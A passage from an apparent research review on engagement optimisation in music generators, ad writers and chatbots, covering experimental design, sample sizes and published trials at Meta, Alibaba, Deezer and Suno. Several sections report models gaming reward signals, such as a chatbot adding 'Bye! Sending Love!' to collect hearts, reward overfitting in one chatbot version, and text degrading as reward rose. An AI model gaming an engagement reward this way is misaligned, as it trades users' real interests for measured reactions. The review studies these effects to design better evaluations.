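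Skips were still informative. Training the program on real thumbs-down and skips, instead of songs picked at random, made it about 6 percentage points better at ranking a song a user liked above one the same user disliked.

Replays are ambiguous in a different way. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), by Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues at the French streaming service Deezer, describes earlier findings that interest in a new song usually rises over the first few plays and then falls as people tire of it. People may replay a song only a few times because they dislike it, or because they have not yet heard it enough to like it. A one-week study could easily miss the peak, so it would be better to keep the player available for a month or more.

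### Gains on the trained signal

Deezer's researchers count a play as a listen if it lasts at least 30 seconds, a threshold much of the industry also uses to decide payments. Suppose developers tuned a generator on this signal, and an experiment produced these hypothetical results.

| Generator | Skipped before 30 seconds | Played to the end | Replayed within a week | Rating after the whole song (1 to 5) |
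|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 45% | 6% | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuned on well-liked songs | 35% | 51% | 8% | 3.5 |
| Tuned on 30-second plays | 28% | 47% | 6% | 3.2 |

The generator tuned on 30-second plays has by far the fewest early skips, but has hardly improved on anything else. Most of the listeners it gained in the first half-minute left before the end. This is what we would expect from engagement optimisation, because a song that opens with its chorus and then goes nowhere earns the same reward as a song that is good all the way through. (Similarly, a generator tuned on choices between 20-second clips, as MusicRL was, has had no direct encouragement to improve its third minute.)

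A generator that imitates good songs should not show this concentration. The fine-tuned generator learned from the openings, second verses and endings of those songs, and it improved on all four measures.

Judging the later part of a song using only people who got past 30 seconds can be misleading. Suppose 100 people hear a song from the base model, of whom 60 are keen on this kind of music and 40 are lukewarm. In the first 30 seconds, 30 lukewarm listeners skip. Later, the other 10 lukewarm listeners skip, along with 6 keen ones. So 16 of the 70 people who got past 30 seconds (23%) skipped after that point.

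The tuned model makes a song with a better opening and the same continuation. Only 15 lukewarm listeners skip in the first 30 seconds, and the other 25 skip later, along with the same 6 keen ones. Now 31 of the 85 remaining listeners (36%) skip after 30 seconds. The later part looks worse although it hasn't changed, because the better opening kept people who were always likely to leave. Comparing completions avoids this error here, as 54 people finish the song in both cases. Another solution is to start some plays 30 seconds into the song, so that the opening can't filter the listeners.

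Gains on different scales are also hard to compare. A 12-point drop in early skips may be large or small relative to a 0.1 rise in ratings. The generator fine-tuned on well-liked songs provides a baseline by showing how much ratings rise when early skips fall without engagement optimisation.

A fourth generator, tuned on ratings of whole songs, would make the test much stronger. It might get higher ratings than the generator tuned on 30-second plays but also more early skips. If so, a single scale of quality couldn't explain both results, because a generator that was simply better would do better on both measures.

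The nearest evidence comes from a recommender. *Hard Negative Sampling for Music Recommendation* (Mei, Bembom and Ehmann, 2024) describes a one-week test with 8 million Pandora users. The new recommender, trained to predict thumbs-up, raised the rate of thumbs-up by 2.4% and completed plays by 0.8% compared with the old one. The larger gain was on the signal it was trained to predict, as the argument implies, but completed plays may just be harder to change. A recommender also chooses among existing songs instead of making new ones.

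The experiments on tuned music generators discussed earlier do not fill this gap. Listeners in the MusicRL, SMART and DRAGON studies rated or compared short clips, and the published comparisons do not include skips or return visits. Singh and colleagues used listening times in training but judged the improvement by ratings.

Gordon, Mahari and colleagues (2022) came closer to the right setting with Artificial.fm, the online station they describe in *Co-creation and ownership for AI radio*. It played songs from OpenAI's generator Jukebox and had a method for using listeners' ratings to choose the artist and genre prompts for later songs. At the time of writing, the station had collected 522 ratings from 40 people, and they left evaluating the method to future work. Jukebox took about 20 hours to make 20 seconds of audio, which would have made a large trial slow, but current generators are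 fast enough for the experiment described here.

### How better quality can produce the same pattern

Cleaner sound could also reduce early skips more than it improves any other measure. Montecchio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed only about 750 milliseconds to make an aesthetic judgement. If tuning removes an unpleasant hiss, people who would have left at once will stay, so the gain will appear in the first few seconds. Early skips are also so common that there is plenty of room to reduce them. Ratings of whole songs, by contrast, may differ so much from person to person that a real but small gain goes undetected.

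The most direct check is a comparison with the version tuned on audio quality alone, described in an earlier section. If that version's gains are just as concentrated in the first 30 seconds, that concentration is not evidence of training on skips.

An easier check is to add a little hiss to some of the human songs and measure how skips and ratings change. Suppose the hiss raises early skips by 6 points and lowers ratings by 0.3. If tuning reduces early skips by 12 points without changing ratings, less hiss probably doesn't explain the drop. The experimenter should repeat this with other faults, such as muffled vocals, because each may affect skips differently.

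A generator's songs may get far fewer early skips than their ratings would suggest. Imitation can also produce this pattern if songwriters already favour strong openings because streaming services pay only for plays that reach 30 seconds. The playlist therefore includes held-out human songs. If they show the same pattern, imitation may be enough to explain it in the generator's songs. Imitation would be a less likely explanation if the tuned generator's songs had fewer early skips than the human songs but lower completion rates and ratings.

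### How many plays and listeners

Small differences in skip rates take a lot of plays to detect. Suppose that people skip 25% of the base model's songs and 23% of the tuned model's. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.02² ≈ 7,150

plays in each arm, where an arm is the set of plays for one version. A standard correction for the fact that skips come in whole numbers raises this to about 7,300.

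The formula treats every play as independent, but some people skip nearly everything and others hardly skip at all. If each listener supplies 20 plays, and the correlation between two plays by the same listener is 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9.

The experiment then needs about 21,000 plays per arm, from about 1,050 listeners.

This larger figure applies when each listener hears only one version. In a mixed playlist, a habitual skipper skips songs from both versions, so the habit largely cancels out of the comparison. If the habit affects both versions equally, about 6,500 plays of each are enough. With ten plays of each version per person, the experiment needs about 650 listeners in total instead of 2,100.

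This doesn't help with return visits, because they require separate stations and give only one result per person. Detecting a rise in the return rate from 30% to 33% takes about 3,800 listeners per arm, however many songs each one hears.

Because songs vary as well as listeners, the experimenter should use several hundred songs and treat both songs and listeners as samples in the analysis. Seven thousand plays of five songs would mostly provide evidence about those five songs. The experimenter should also choose the main comparison in advance, because with five measures and several time limits for a skip, at least one gain will often look concentrated by chance.

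### The effect of the label "AI-generated"

Hiding the source matters because people may judge a song differently if they think a computer made it. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, tested this with 178 people and 76 instrumental tracks from two commercial generators, Suno and Stable Audio. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told a third group that some tracks were by people and some by AI, and asked them to guess which.

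On a scale of 1 to 5, the tracks got an average rating of 3.18 when presented as soundtracks and 2.88 when presented as AI music. Listeners who had to guess the source gave almost the same average rating (2.87) as those who were told it was AI. Asking about the source after every song may therefore lower ratings as much as revealing it does, so an experiment on appeal should ask only once, at the end.

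When Stammer and colleagues adjusted for differences between listeners, the advantage of the soundtrack label fell from 0.30 to 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.43. The interval includes both zero and the original difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They conclude that people's attitudes to AI explained most of the original difference. That seems too strong, because they assigned people to the groups at random and measured attitudes after people had heard the labels and rated the music. Suno's tracks scored 0.59 higher than Stable Audio's, so the choice of generator probably mattered more than the label.

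Other research is just as mixed. Stammer and colleagues cite several experiments that found no consistent bias against AI music. In one series, an AI label lowered ratings of classical excerpts but not of electronic music, perhaps because people expect electronic music to sound artificial. In another experiment, people preferred the same piano performances when they believed the performer was human.

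These studies measured what people said, and a label might affect skips more. In a survey that Deezer (2025) commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening to it. People may not do what they say, and 66% also said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. But if even a few listeners skipped as soon as they saw the label, the survival curve for labelled songs would drop at zero seconds, before those listeners had heard any of the music.

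### Deezer's listening test and fraud figures

The same survey produced the widely reported finding that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. In October 2025, Ipsos played two AI-generated tracks and one human track to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to say correctly which were which.

If success means getting all three tracks right, this result is worse than guessing. Tossing a coin for each track would succeed 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of people succeeded. One possible reason is that people tend to assume music is made by humans. Someone who called a random fifth of all tracks AI-generated would get all three right about 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Three tracks is also a very small sample, and others might have been easier to recognise.

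The test didn't measure appeal, and people can believe a human made a song and still find it dull. But its result helps the blind experiment, because it suggests that most listeners won't work out the source by themselves.

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports on a survey that Deezer published in November 2026. In it, 74% of streaming users said they think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data show that 57% of people do. The first figure comes from a survey across eight countries and the second from Deezer's records, so they don't describe the same people. People also may not play every song in their playlists.

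Comparing skips of AI and human songs in a streaming service's logs would be cheaper than running an experiment, but fraud makes the comparison unreliable. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. Such fraud would also skew the predictions of programs that learn to predict popularity from play counts.

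Streaming fraud could imitate the pattern that the experiment looks for. If a fraudster's software played each track for 31 seconds, just long enough to earn a payment, and then moved on, the logs would show almost no early skips and very low completion, as if someone had tuned the generator on 30-second plays.

Removing the fraudulent plays would not make the remaining listeners typical. Deezer keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations, and they make up only 1% to 3% of streams. People who do play them have mostly found them another way, perhaps by searching or following a link. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) announced a switch, due before the end of 2026, that lets users exclude AI-generated music when they search. The people who dislike AI music most will then disappear from the data, so the skip rate for AI music may fall even if the songs don't change.

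## Randomised trials with users of live products

Streaming logs are hard to interpret because people choose what they play and some plays come from bots. A company can avoid both problems by randomly assigning its users to different versions of a generator, so that fraud and attitudes to AI affect every version about equally. Companies have published such trials for advertisements, chatbots and suggested questions, though apparently not for songs. The conclusions a trial can support about engagement optimisation depend mostly on its control arm, the version with which the new generator is compared.

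### An imitation model against one trained on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant trial, which compared two versions of a model that rewrites advertisements on Facebook. An advertiser enters text, the model suggests other wordings, and the advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. Up to five wordings of the same ad can run at once.

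The control was an imitation model, a small version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on rewritten ads. A larger Llama model wrote some of the rewrites and contractors wrote the rest, following instructions such as "make clear" and "pose as a question".

Meta then trained this model further to produce AdLlama, using what the paper calls reinforcement learning with performance feedback. The feedback came from an older tool that let advertisers test several wordings of their own. The team built about 7 million pairs of ads that had the same picture and target audience and differed only in their main text. The preferred text in each pair was the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared). The ads were paired because a restaurant's ad and an estate agent's ad would get different rates whatever their wording.

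The resulting reward model picked the higher-click text in only about 57% of new pairs. Some of its apparent errors were probably mislabelled pairs, since a text needed only 2,000 appearances to qualify. If two texts with true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% appeared 2,000 times each, the better one would have the higher recorded click rate only about 71% of the time. The older tool also steered each ad towards its most successful wording, so the two texts in a pair may have reached different people. The reward model may therefore have learned about audiences as well as wording.

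During training, the team subtracted the usual KL penalty from the reward, and a length penalty because the model tended to write too much. Even so, after enough training the reward kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The team chose an earlier checkpoint using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

### What happened to clicks

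Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, Meta gave the imitation model to 17,632 American advertisers and AdLlama to 17,217. AdLlama raised click-through rate by 6.7% relative to the imitation model (p = 0.0296), from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13.2%, so the trial provides good evidence of a gain but little information about its size.

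The 6.7% comes from a regression that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate and other characteristics. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%. The adjustment roughly halved the gain, possibly because some large advertisers in the AdLlama group happened to have more clickable ads before the trial. Jiang and colleagues present the unadjusted figures as supporting evidence, which is fair for the direction of the effect.

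Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), but not noticeably more ads. This suggests that they preferred AdLlama's texts, so the trial measured appeal to both the advertisers who chose the texts and the Facebook users who clicked on the ads.

Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to measure precisely. Because a click doesn't show that anyone bought anything, their claim that AdLlama substantially improved advertisers' return on investment goes further than the data. Facebook users could also see ads from both groups, so some clicks on AdLlama's ads may have replaced clicks on the control group's. If every advertiser had used AdLlama, total clicks might have risen by less than the difference between the two groups.

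### What the ad trial isolates

Random assignment shows that giving advertisers AdLlama caused the extra clicks. It doesn't show that training on a click reward was necessary, because AdLlama also had information the imitation model lacked. In terms of the earlier two-by-two experiment, the imitation model learned from examples that nobody had selected for clicks, and AdLlama had the same training followed by training on an engagement reward. Neither model was trained to imitate ads that had already attracted many clicks, and a model trained that way might have done just as well.

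AdLlama's additional training used about 5.5 million real ad texts and included a penalty for length. Some of the gain could have come from this training or from shorter text, regardless of what the reward model had learned about clicks.

The advertisers' choices could have changed the result in either direction. They might have rejected AdLlama's most clickable suggestions as too pushy, or used its suggestions so much more often that a small improvement in wording had a large effect. The trial measured clicks on all of an advertiser's new ads of the relevant type, including those with no AI-written text, so the effect on the ads that used AdLlama's wording may have been larger than 6.7%.

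More variations can also raise clicks without any improvement in the average text, because Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that do best. Suppose that the click-through rates of an ad's variations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, that the system always finds the best one, and that half of all ads go from three variations to four. With these invented figures, the overall click-through rate would rise by about 1.6%, about a quarter of the gain Meta found, even if the new texts were no better than the old ones.

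Four further arms would help to separate these explanations.

| Possible cause of the gain | Extra arm | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from high-click ads, with or without a reward | Fine-tune the imitation model to turn the lower-click text in each pair into the higher-click one | This arm matches AdLlama |
| Extra practice or the length penalty | Repeat AdLlama's training with the reward scores shuffled among the texts for each prompt | This arm also beats the imitation model |
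| Advertisers' choice of texts | Let the system choose the same number of suggestions at random from each model | AdLlama's advantage shrinks |
| The delivery system's choice of texts | Show every variation to an equally large random group of users | AdLlama's advantage shrinks |

The last two arms change the product instead of the model, so each would have to run with both the imitation model and AdLlama. A streaming service would need the same precautions. If its recommender promotes the songs people finish, a generator that makes more songs per request could appear to make better ones.

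### Eight trials of Meta's chat characters

The trials of Meta's chat characters used a different control, the version of the chatbot already in use. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions and released the last eight to the public between August 2024 and March 2025. They tested each release in a seven-day trial, typically giving the new version to 10% of users and the existing version to another 10%.

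They measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the arm, including people who never used the chatbot that week. Depth is the total amount of activity, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who were active at all.

Depth can fall even if nobody uses the chatbot less. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in the control arm chat and send 20 messages each. In the other arm, 400 people do the same, and the new version also attracts 40 users who send five messages each. Total messages rise by 2.5%, but depth falls from 20 to 18.6 messages per user. Dividing messages by everyone assigned to the arm would avoid this problem.

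The two right-hand columns of the table show how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's. One column uses conversations with the public, and the other uses internal conversations from staff and contractors testing the chatbot.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Predicted wins, public | Predicted wins, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
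| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues' estimates are positive for both breadth and depth in six of the eight versions. They report seven, but their estimate for version 8's breadth is slightly negative. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 have 95% confidence intervals above zero for both measures.

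### Why behaviour was not the main reward

The team's classifiers predicted five kinds of behaviour: continuing the conversation, reacting with a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down and writing feedback. The team eventually used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning. The main reward came from annotators' paired choices.

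Users' behaviour was noisy, and it was also misleading in ways that a generator could exploit. Users often gave no reaction to a useful clarifying question and a thumbs-up to the answer that followed, so a model rewarded for thumbs-up would learn to ask fewer questions. People also tended to react while saying goodbye, which made flattery and good wishes look like the cause of the reaction. Romantic role play and requests for pictures had different ratios of positive to negative reactions, so a classifier could do well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply. It could also rely on whether the user had seemed happy earlier.

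Paired choices avoid some of these problems because both replies follow the same conversation. The team could also discard pairs in which the replies differed greatly in length or number of emojis, which isn't possible when a user has seen only one reply. Annotators' choices are still noisy. In one experiment, reward models predicted a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time when three annotators agreed on a pair.

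An annotator's choice between two replies is also quite different from what users do over a week, so live trials were needed to test whether training mainly on annotators' opinions changed users' behaviour. The new version usually increased engagement.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 looked like the best update so far when the reward model scored it on conversations with the public. It won 70.7% of comparisons on those conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live trial, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%.

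Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had overfitted to the conversations used to train the reward model. A second set of conversations can reveal this because a reward model learns to favour some features that improve replies everywhere and others that only happened to accompany good replies in its training data. Training the chatbot with that reward model increases both. Only the first kind should reliably improve replies in other conversations, so a win rate that rises on one set and drops below 50% on another is a warning of overfitting.

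A disagreement between the two sets of conversations isn't proof of overfitting. Staff and contractors sometimes challenge a character deliberately to see if it stays in role, so an update that pleases the public could still annoy them. Offline scores alone could not have shown which set to trust, but the live trial did, and its result matched the internal set. Comparing two sets also won't reveal errors that affect both, such as a tendency to overrate cheerful replies.

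After version 12, the team decided to keep predicted wins below 65%, but the table doesn't support such a simple limit. Version 11 had already exceeded it successfully, and version 14 later had the largest gain in breadth with predicted wins of 68.1%, although a second type of reward model put that figure at 64.0%. The gap between the two sets separates version 12 from the others much better, at 27 points compared with 11 for version 14, but one failure isn't enough to set a reliable threshold for the gap either.

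Developers of a song generator could make a similar check. If they trained the reward model on skips from workout playlists, they could score each new version on requests from people who listen while cooking or studying. If a version improved only on the workout requests, they would need a live trial before concluding that listeners in general would like it more.

### Beating an imitation model and beating last month's version

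The Facebook trial supports the claim that click-based training, together with the data it used, improved on a particular imitation model. The chat trials support the narrower claim that each successful version engaged users more than the version it replaced. Both versions in each comparison had already received reward training, so even a long series of wins can't show how an imitation model would have performed.

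Much can change between two versions besides the reward. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues attribute its 1.7% gain in breadth over a text-only chatbot to that ability. Version 10 began to offer pictures without being asked, which they describe as the main source of its improvement. Neither result is much evidence of whether training had made the chatbot's writing more engaging.

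The team also ran trials that changed one thing at a time. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained one copy on prompts from recent conversations and another on prompts from conversations with older versions of the model. The recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. In another trial, two reward-training algorithms produced a 1.5% difference in breadth. These trials were well controlled, but each compared two ways of doing reward training.

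Repeated wins over the previous version may also reflect less overall improvement than one would expect. Before the public launch, annotators slightly preferred each new version to its predecessor, with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%, but version 7 won only 46.2% of comparisons with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

If each public version was tested against its immediate predecessor, multiplying the eight results gives a total rise of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. But each trial lasted only a week. If users enjoy any change of style for a few days, every version could beat the last without a lasting gain. The usual remedy is to keep a small random group on version 8 throughout and compare it with version 15 at the end. To separate engagement optimisation from imitation, another group should stay on a model trained only to imitate. The checkpoint from before reward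 training doesn't fully qualify, because the team had already used reward models to select some of its fine-tuning data.

### Changing only the weight on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a trial with a better control for isolating an engagement signal. Meta trained three copies of its assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) on a classifier's prediction that the user would react with a heart.

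The smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Because the control had reward training too, the difference can't be due to reward training in general. But the trial had no imitation arm, so it can't show whether fine-tuning on replies that had received hearts would have worked as well.

Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand. If each prompt gets one reply, the trial guarantees at least a million messages per arm. With that minimum, we would expect roughly 1,000 hearts in the control arm and 1,097 and 1,280 in the other two. The increase to 1,280 is far larger than chance would explain, but the increase to 1,097 is only about twice its standard error, and is even weaker evidence of an effect if a few users gave many of the hearts.

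The tuned assistants became more cheerful, and their helpfulness scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, the model learned to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which exploits users' habit of reacting at the end of a conversation. This is good evidence that the signal shaped the output, because a model imitating ordinary conversations would be unlikely to say goodbye so often. Two engagement signals can also conflict, since a model that says goodbye early may collect more hearts but have shorter conversations.

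### Imitation and reward training in the same trial

*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Alibaba of an assistant that suggests questions for the user to ask next. The trial included a prompted model, an imitation model and three reward-trained models, all running at the same time. Over one week, the researchers measured how often users clicked on a suggestion.

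Fine-tuning on carefully prepared examples raised the click-through rate by 27% over prompting alone. Reward training afterwards brought the total gain to between 35% and 48%, depending on the algorithm. This imitation step therefore accounted for more than half of even the largest gain, at least when it came first. The best reward-trained model had a click-through rate 16.7% higher than the imitation model's.

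Predicted clicks had a weight of 0.4 in the reward, and a language model's judgement of whether each suggestion met a list of quality standards had a weight of 0.6. A separate reward encouraged the suggestions to cover different needs. In offline comparisons, human judges liked the suggestions less when Liu and colleagues removed predicted clicks from the reward, but removing the variety reward did about as much harm. A live arm trained without predicted clicks would show how much of the 16.7% depended on them.

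The published p-values may also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.02 for a 3.25% difference between two reward-trained models that each had a small share of the traffic. They report p = 0.003 for the 16.7% difference between one of those models and the imitation model, which had 80% of the traffic. If the first p-value is right, the second should be many orders of magnitude smaller. The test they describe also treats clicks as independent, although they assigned whole users to each arm.

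In *PushGen* (2025), a generator fine-tuned by imitation writes several candidate phone notifications for short videos, and a reward model trained to predict clicks chooses among them. Before fine-tuning, 44% of the generator's texts beat the existing notifications; afterwards, 83% did. That comparison probably relied on predicted clicks, so it is weaker evidence than Alibaba's trial, but it again suggests that a click-trained system can owe much of its success to imitation. Adding an arm that chooses among the same candidates at random would measure what the reward model adds.

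### Replacing users with a simulator

Running a trial arm on live users is expensive, and a bad arm annoys them. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to stand in for users. Given up to 150 events from a person's history on a short-video platform, the model predicts whether that person will like, share, save, dislike or comment on a new video.

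A simulator allows comparisons that are impossible with a real person. Once somebody has seen one video, their mood and history have changed, so nobody can observe how they would have responded to a different one at that moment. A simulator can rate eight candidates from the same history. Li and colleagues used the simulator's predicted ratings, from one to five stars, to train a small model to recommend books, films and local businesses.

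The reward-trained recommender correctly identified which item a real person had preferred in 41.9% of multiple-choice questions about books, 42.8% about films and 38.0% about local businesses. A copy trained to imitate the simulator's written reasoning scored 39.5%, 41.2% and 34.6%. Reward training with simulated engagement therefore had a small advantage when tested against real preferences. However, the model only chose among existing items and did not write anything.

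In another test, the recommender interacted with the simulator for ten turns and earned a higher total reward than the imitation-trained baseline. That test is circular, because the same simulator had trained the recommender. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they ran no trial with live users. The simulator was also only modestly accurate, predicting the five kinds of response correctly 70% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the same language model before training on user histories.

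The two Meta chatbot projects suggest when predicted engagement can be trusted. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the predicted rate of hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change in live trials across ten models, none of which Meta had trained directly on that prediction. The chat characters were a harder test because the reward model's preferences had also guided their training. The rank correlation between their predicted wins on public conversations and the live change in breadth is 0.93 without version 12 and 0.45 with it.

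A simulator could therefore help a company decide which song generators to test in a live trial, provided that the company had not trained them on the simulator's scores. The simulator would be least reliable for the most important arm here, the generator trained to raise predicted engagement. A generator that has learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes will score higher than the imitation model in simulation, even if real listeners would not engage with it more.

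## Observational studies of commercial generators and published outputs

Most of the designs described so far need access that only the developer has. Outsiders can't run the base model or assign the company's users to different versions. They also don't know what is in the training data, so they have to guess which reference set to use when measuring how far outputs are from real music. They can study only songs that people have published, songs they generate themselves through the company's website, and the company's own statements. Companies also change and withdraw their models, sometimes before anyone has studied them.

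### What Suno has said about v6

Suno replaced all its models in September 2026. *Introducing v6*, by its chief executive (Shulman, 2026), describes the features of three new models, v6, v6-wild and v6-mini, but not how the company trained them.

The details about training come from interviews with Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer. He told Music Business Worldwide (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026) that Suno had trained v6 from scratch on different data from its predecessors. He listed licensed music, user data and, most importantly in his view, what the team had learned about what users want. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* identifies the licensed music as Warner's and reports that Suno drew on what it had learned about preferences from its earlier models. The data include no recordings from Universal or Sony, both of which are suing Suno over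 the training of those earlier models.

Suno says that "user data" means preferences, although the term could suggest songs that people uploaded. The website makes two versions of each song, and the company uses "signals" about which one the user preferred. Its terms of service would also let it train on what users submit. Before v6, Shulman had already said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman* that the company collects preference data, does research on it, and feeds it back into the models by reinforcement learning.

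This is fairly good evidence that Suno uses preference tuning, and so does more than imitate its training data. Whether this also counts as engagement optimisation depends on the preference signals, which Suno has not specified. They could be stated choices, like the trophies in MusicRL, or behaviour, such as playing one version to the end.

### What remains unknown about v6

Nobody outside Suno can say how much of v6's appeal comes from tuning. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that much of the models' improvement comes from things other than training data, such as tuning on preferences. He may be right, but the company has an interest in saying so while its data lacks music from two of the largest labels, which are suing over its past use of their music. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* reports that he declined to explain how the models work.

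The licensed data could also be an engagement-selected corpus. Warner decided which music to provide, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether it chose hits, obscure recordings or a mix.

It is also unclear what Suno carried over from its earlier models. It may have reused only general know-how. But if it reused old preference labels, or a reward model trained on them, recordings missing from v6's training data could still influence v6. For example, if users preferred old outputs that resembled well-known Universal songs, the reward model would have learned to favour features of those songs.

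The name "v6" may not refer to a fixed model. Music from BMG and Believe was still being added at launch, so a song made in December could come from a different model than one made in September. Outside researchers should record the date each song was made as well as the version.

Researchers can no longer generate songs with older versions of Suno. The company agreed to retire them in its November 2025 settlement with Warner, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026).

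Some users compared the versions informally. MusicRadar's *I'm cancelling my subscription* quotes complaints that v6's songs are muffled and more alike, including from someone who had spent two days trying familiar prompts on it. Some users blame a smaller training set, which is plausible, but heavier preference tuning or a lower temperature could also make songs more alike. The complaints are weak evidence because the users knew which version they were hearing and satisfied users had less reason to post.

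### Predicting which published songs become popular

Collections of published songs are much larger than anything an outsider could generate. In *APEX*, Husain and Herremans (2026) used two such collections, one from Suno and one from its rival Udio, with each song's stream and like counts. They removed duplicates, songs with no streams, and songs released in the two weeks before the data were collected, then trained a predictor on about 211,000 songs, or some 10,000 hours of audio.

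The predictor, APEX, uses embeddings from MERT, the music encoder behind some of the distance measures discussed earlier, to predict seven scores. Two measure popularity, based on a song's rank by streams and by likes. A song at the 80th percentile gets 50 out of 100, and the median song gets about 12. The other five are aesthetic scores for coherence, musicality, memorability, clarity and naturalness.

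On songs outside its training data, APEX's predictions correlated at about 0.35 with the streams score and 0.41 with the likes score. Correlations for the aesthetic scores reached 0.75. Another program, trained on experts' ratings of other songs, supplied the aesthetic labels, and no person rated these songs. One program can often learn to reproduce another's scores from the same audio, so the higher correlations don't show that quality is easier to hear than popularity.

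Husain and Herremans conclude that popularity and aesthetic quality are complementary, meaning that each contains information the other lacks. Training on both did not improve the popularity predictions. This result is compatible with their conclusion but doesn't establish it, since the embeddings may already have contained whatever the aesthetic labels could add. Husain and Herremans do not report the correlation between popularity and aesthetic scores across songs, which would have been a more direct test.

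Husain and Herremans's better evidence comes from Music Arena, where people hear two clips made from the same prompt by different generators and vote for one. They used 1,259 votes on clips from 11 systems that APEX had not been trained on. They trained classifiers to predict the winner from APEX's scores and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random pair won by the first clip above a random pair won by the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The best classifier scored 0.614 with the popularity scores alone and 0.642 with the aesthetic scores as well.

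All five types of classifier improved at least slightly when given the aesthetic scores. But each AUC has a standard error of about 0.015, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the difference. The best classifier also improved only on instrumental music, and its AUC for songs with vocals fell from 0.572 to 0.560.

### Popularity beyond quality

If popularity and quality are separable, an outsider can check whether a generator's songs are more popular than their quality would suggest. The outsider first uses a large collection of published songs to estimate the average popularity score at each level of aesthetic quality within each genre. If songs from a new version of the generator average 38 for popularity, but published songs with similar aesthetic scores in the same genre average 30, the extra 8 points could come from training on engagement or imitation of popular songs, among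 other things.

Errors in the quality scores can also create such a gap. Suppose that each extra unit of true quality raises popularity by 10 points, but only 60% of the variation in the aesthetic score reflects true quality and the rest is noise. Among the published songs, an extra unit of aesthetic score then goes with only 6 more points of popularity. If a new version improves true quality by one unit and changes nothing else, popularity will rise by 10 points, and the check will show a gap of 4 points even though quality caused the whole rise.

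The popularity counts are also problematic because many of Suno's songs probably have no regular listener except their creator. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that 90% of Suno's users create something on any given day, mostly for the pleasure of making it. 6AM Group's *Suno's AI Music Uploads Surpass Spotify's Entire Catalog Every Two Weeks* reports an output of about 7 million songs a day, citing a Suno investor presentation.

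APEX's filter removes songs with no streams, but it keeps a song that only its creator has played. Because the popularity score depends on rank, a few plays by the creator can raise it a lot. If 30% of the songs in a collection have between three and five plays, a creator who raises a song's count from two to six moves it past all of them. Likes should be less sensitive to repeated plays by one person, which may partly explain why APEX predicts them better.

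Exposure also distorts play counts. A song on the website's front page will collect more plays than an equally good one that is harder to find. Comparing songs by the same creator from the same week helps control for exposure, as well as for the effects of fame and age described earlier. Fraudulent streams may also inflate the counts. The most useful figure is the number of different people, other than the creator, who played a song, but only the platform can supply it.

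Published songs are also the ones their creators chose to keep. Someone who makes 20 versions and publishes the best raises the appeal of the published collection without any change to the generator. If people become pickier between two releases of a generator, the newer release will seem to have improved even if the generator hasn't. To estimate what a generator normally produces, outsiders need to make their own songs and keep all of them.

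### What language models think engages people

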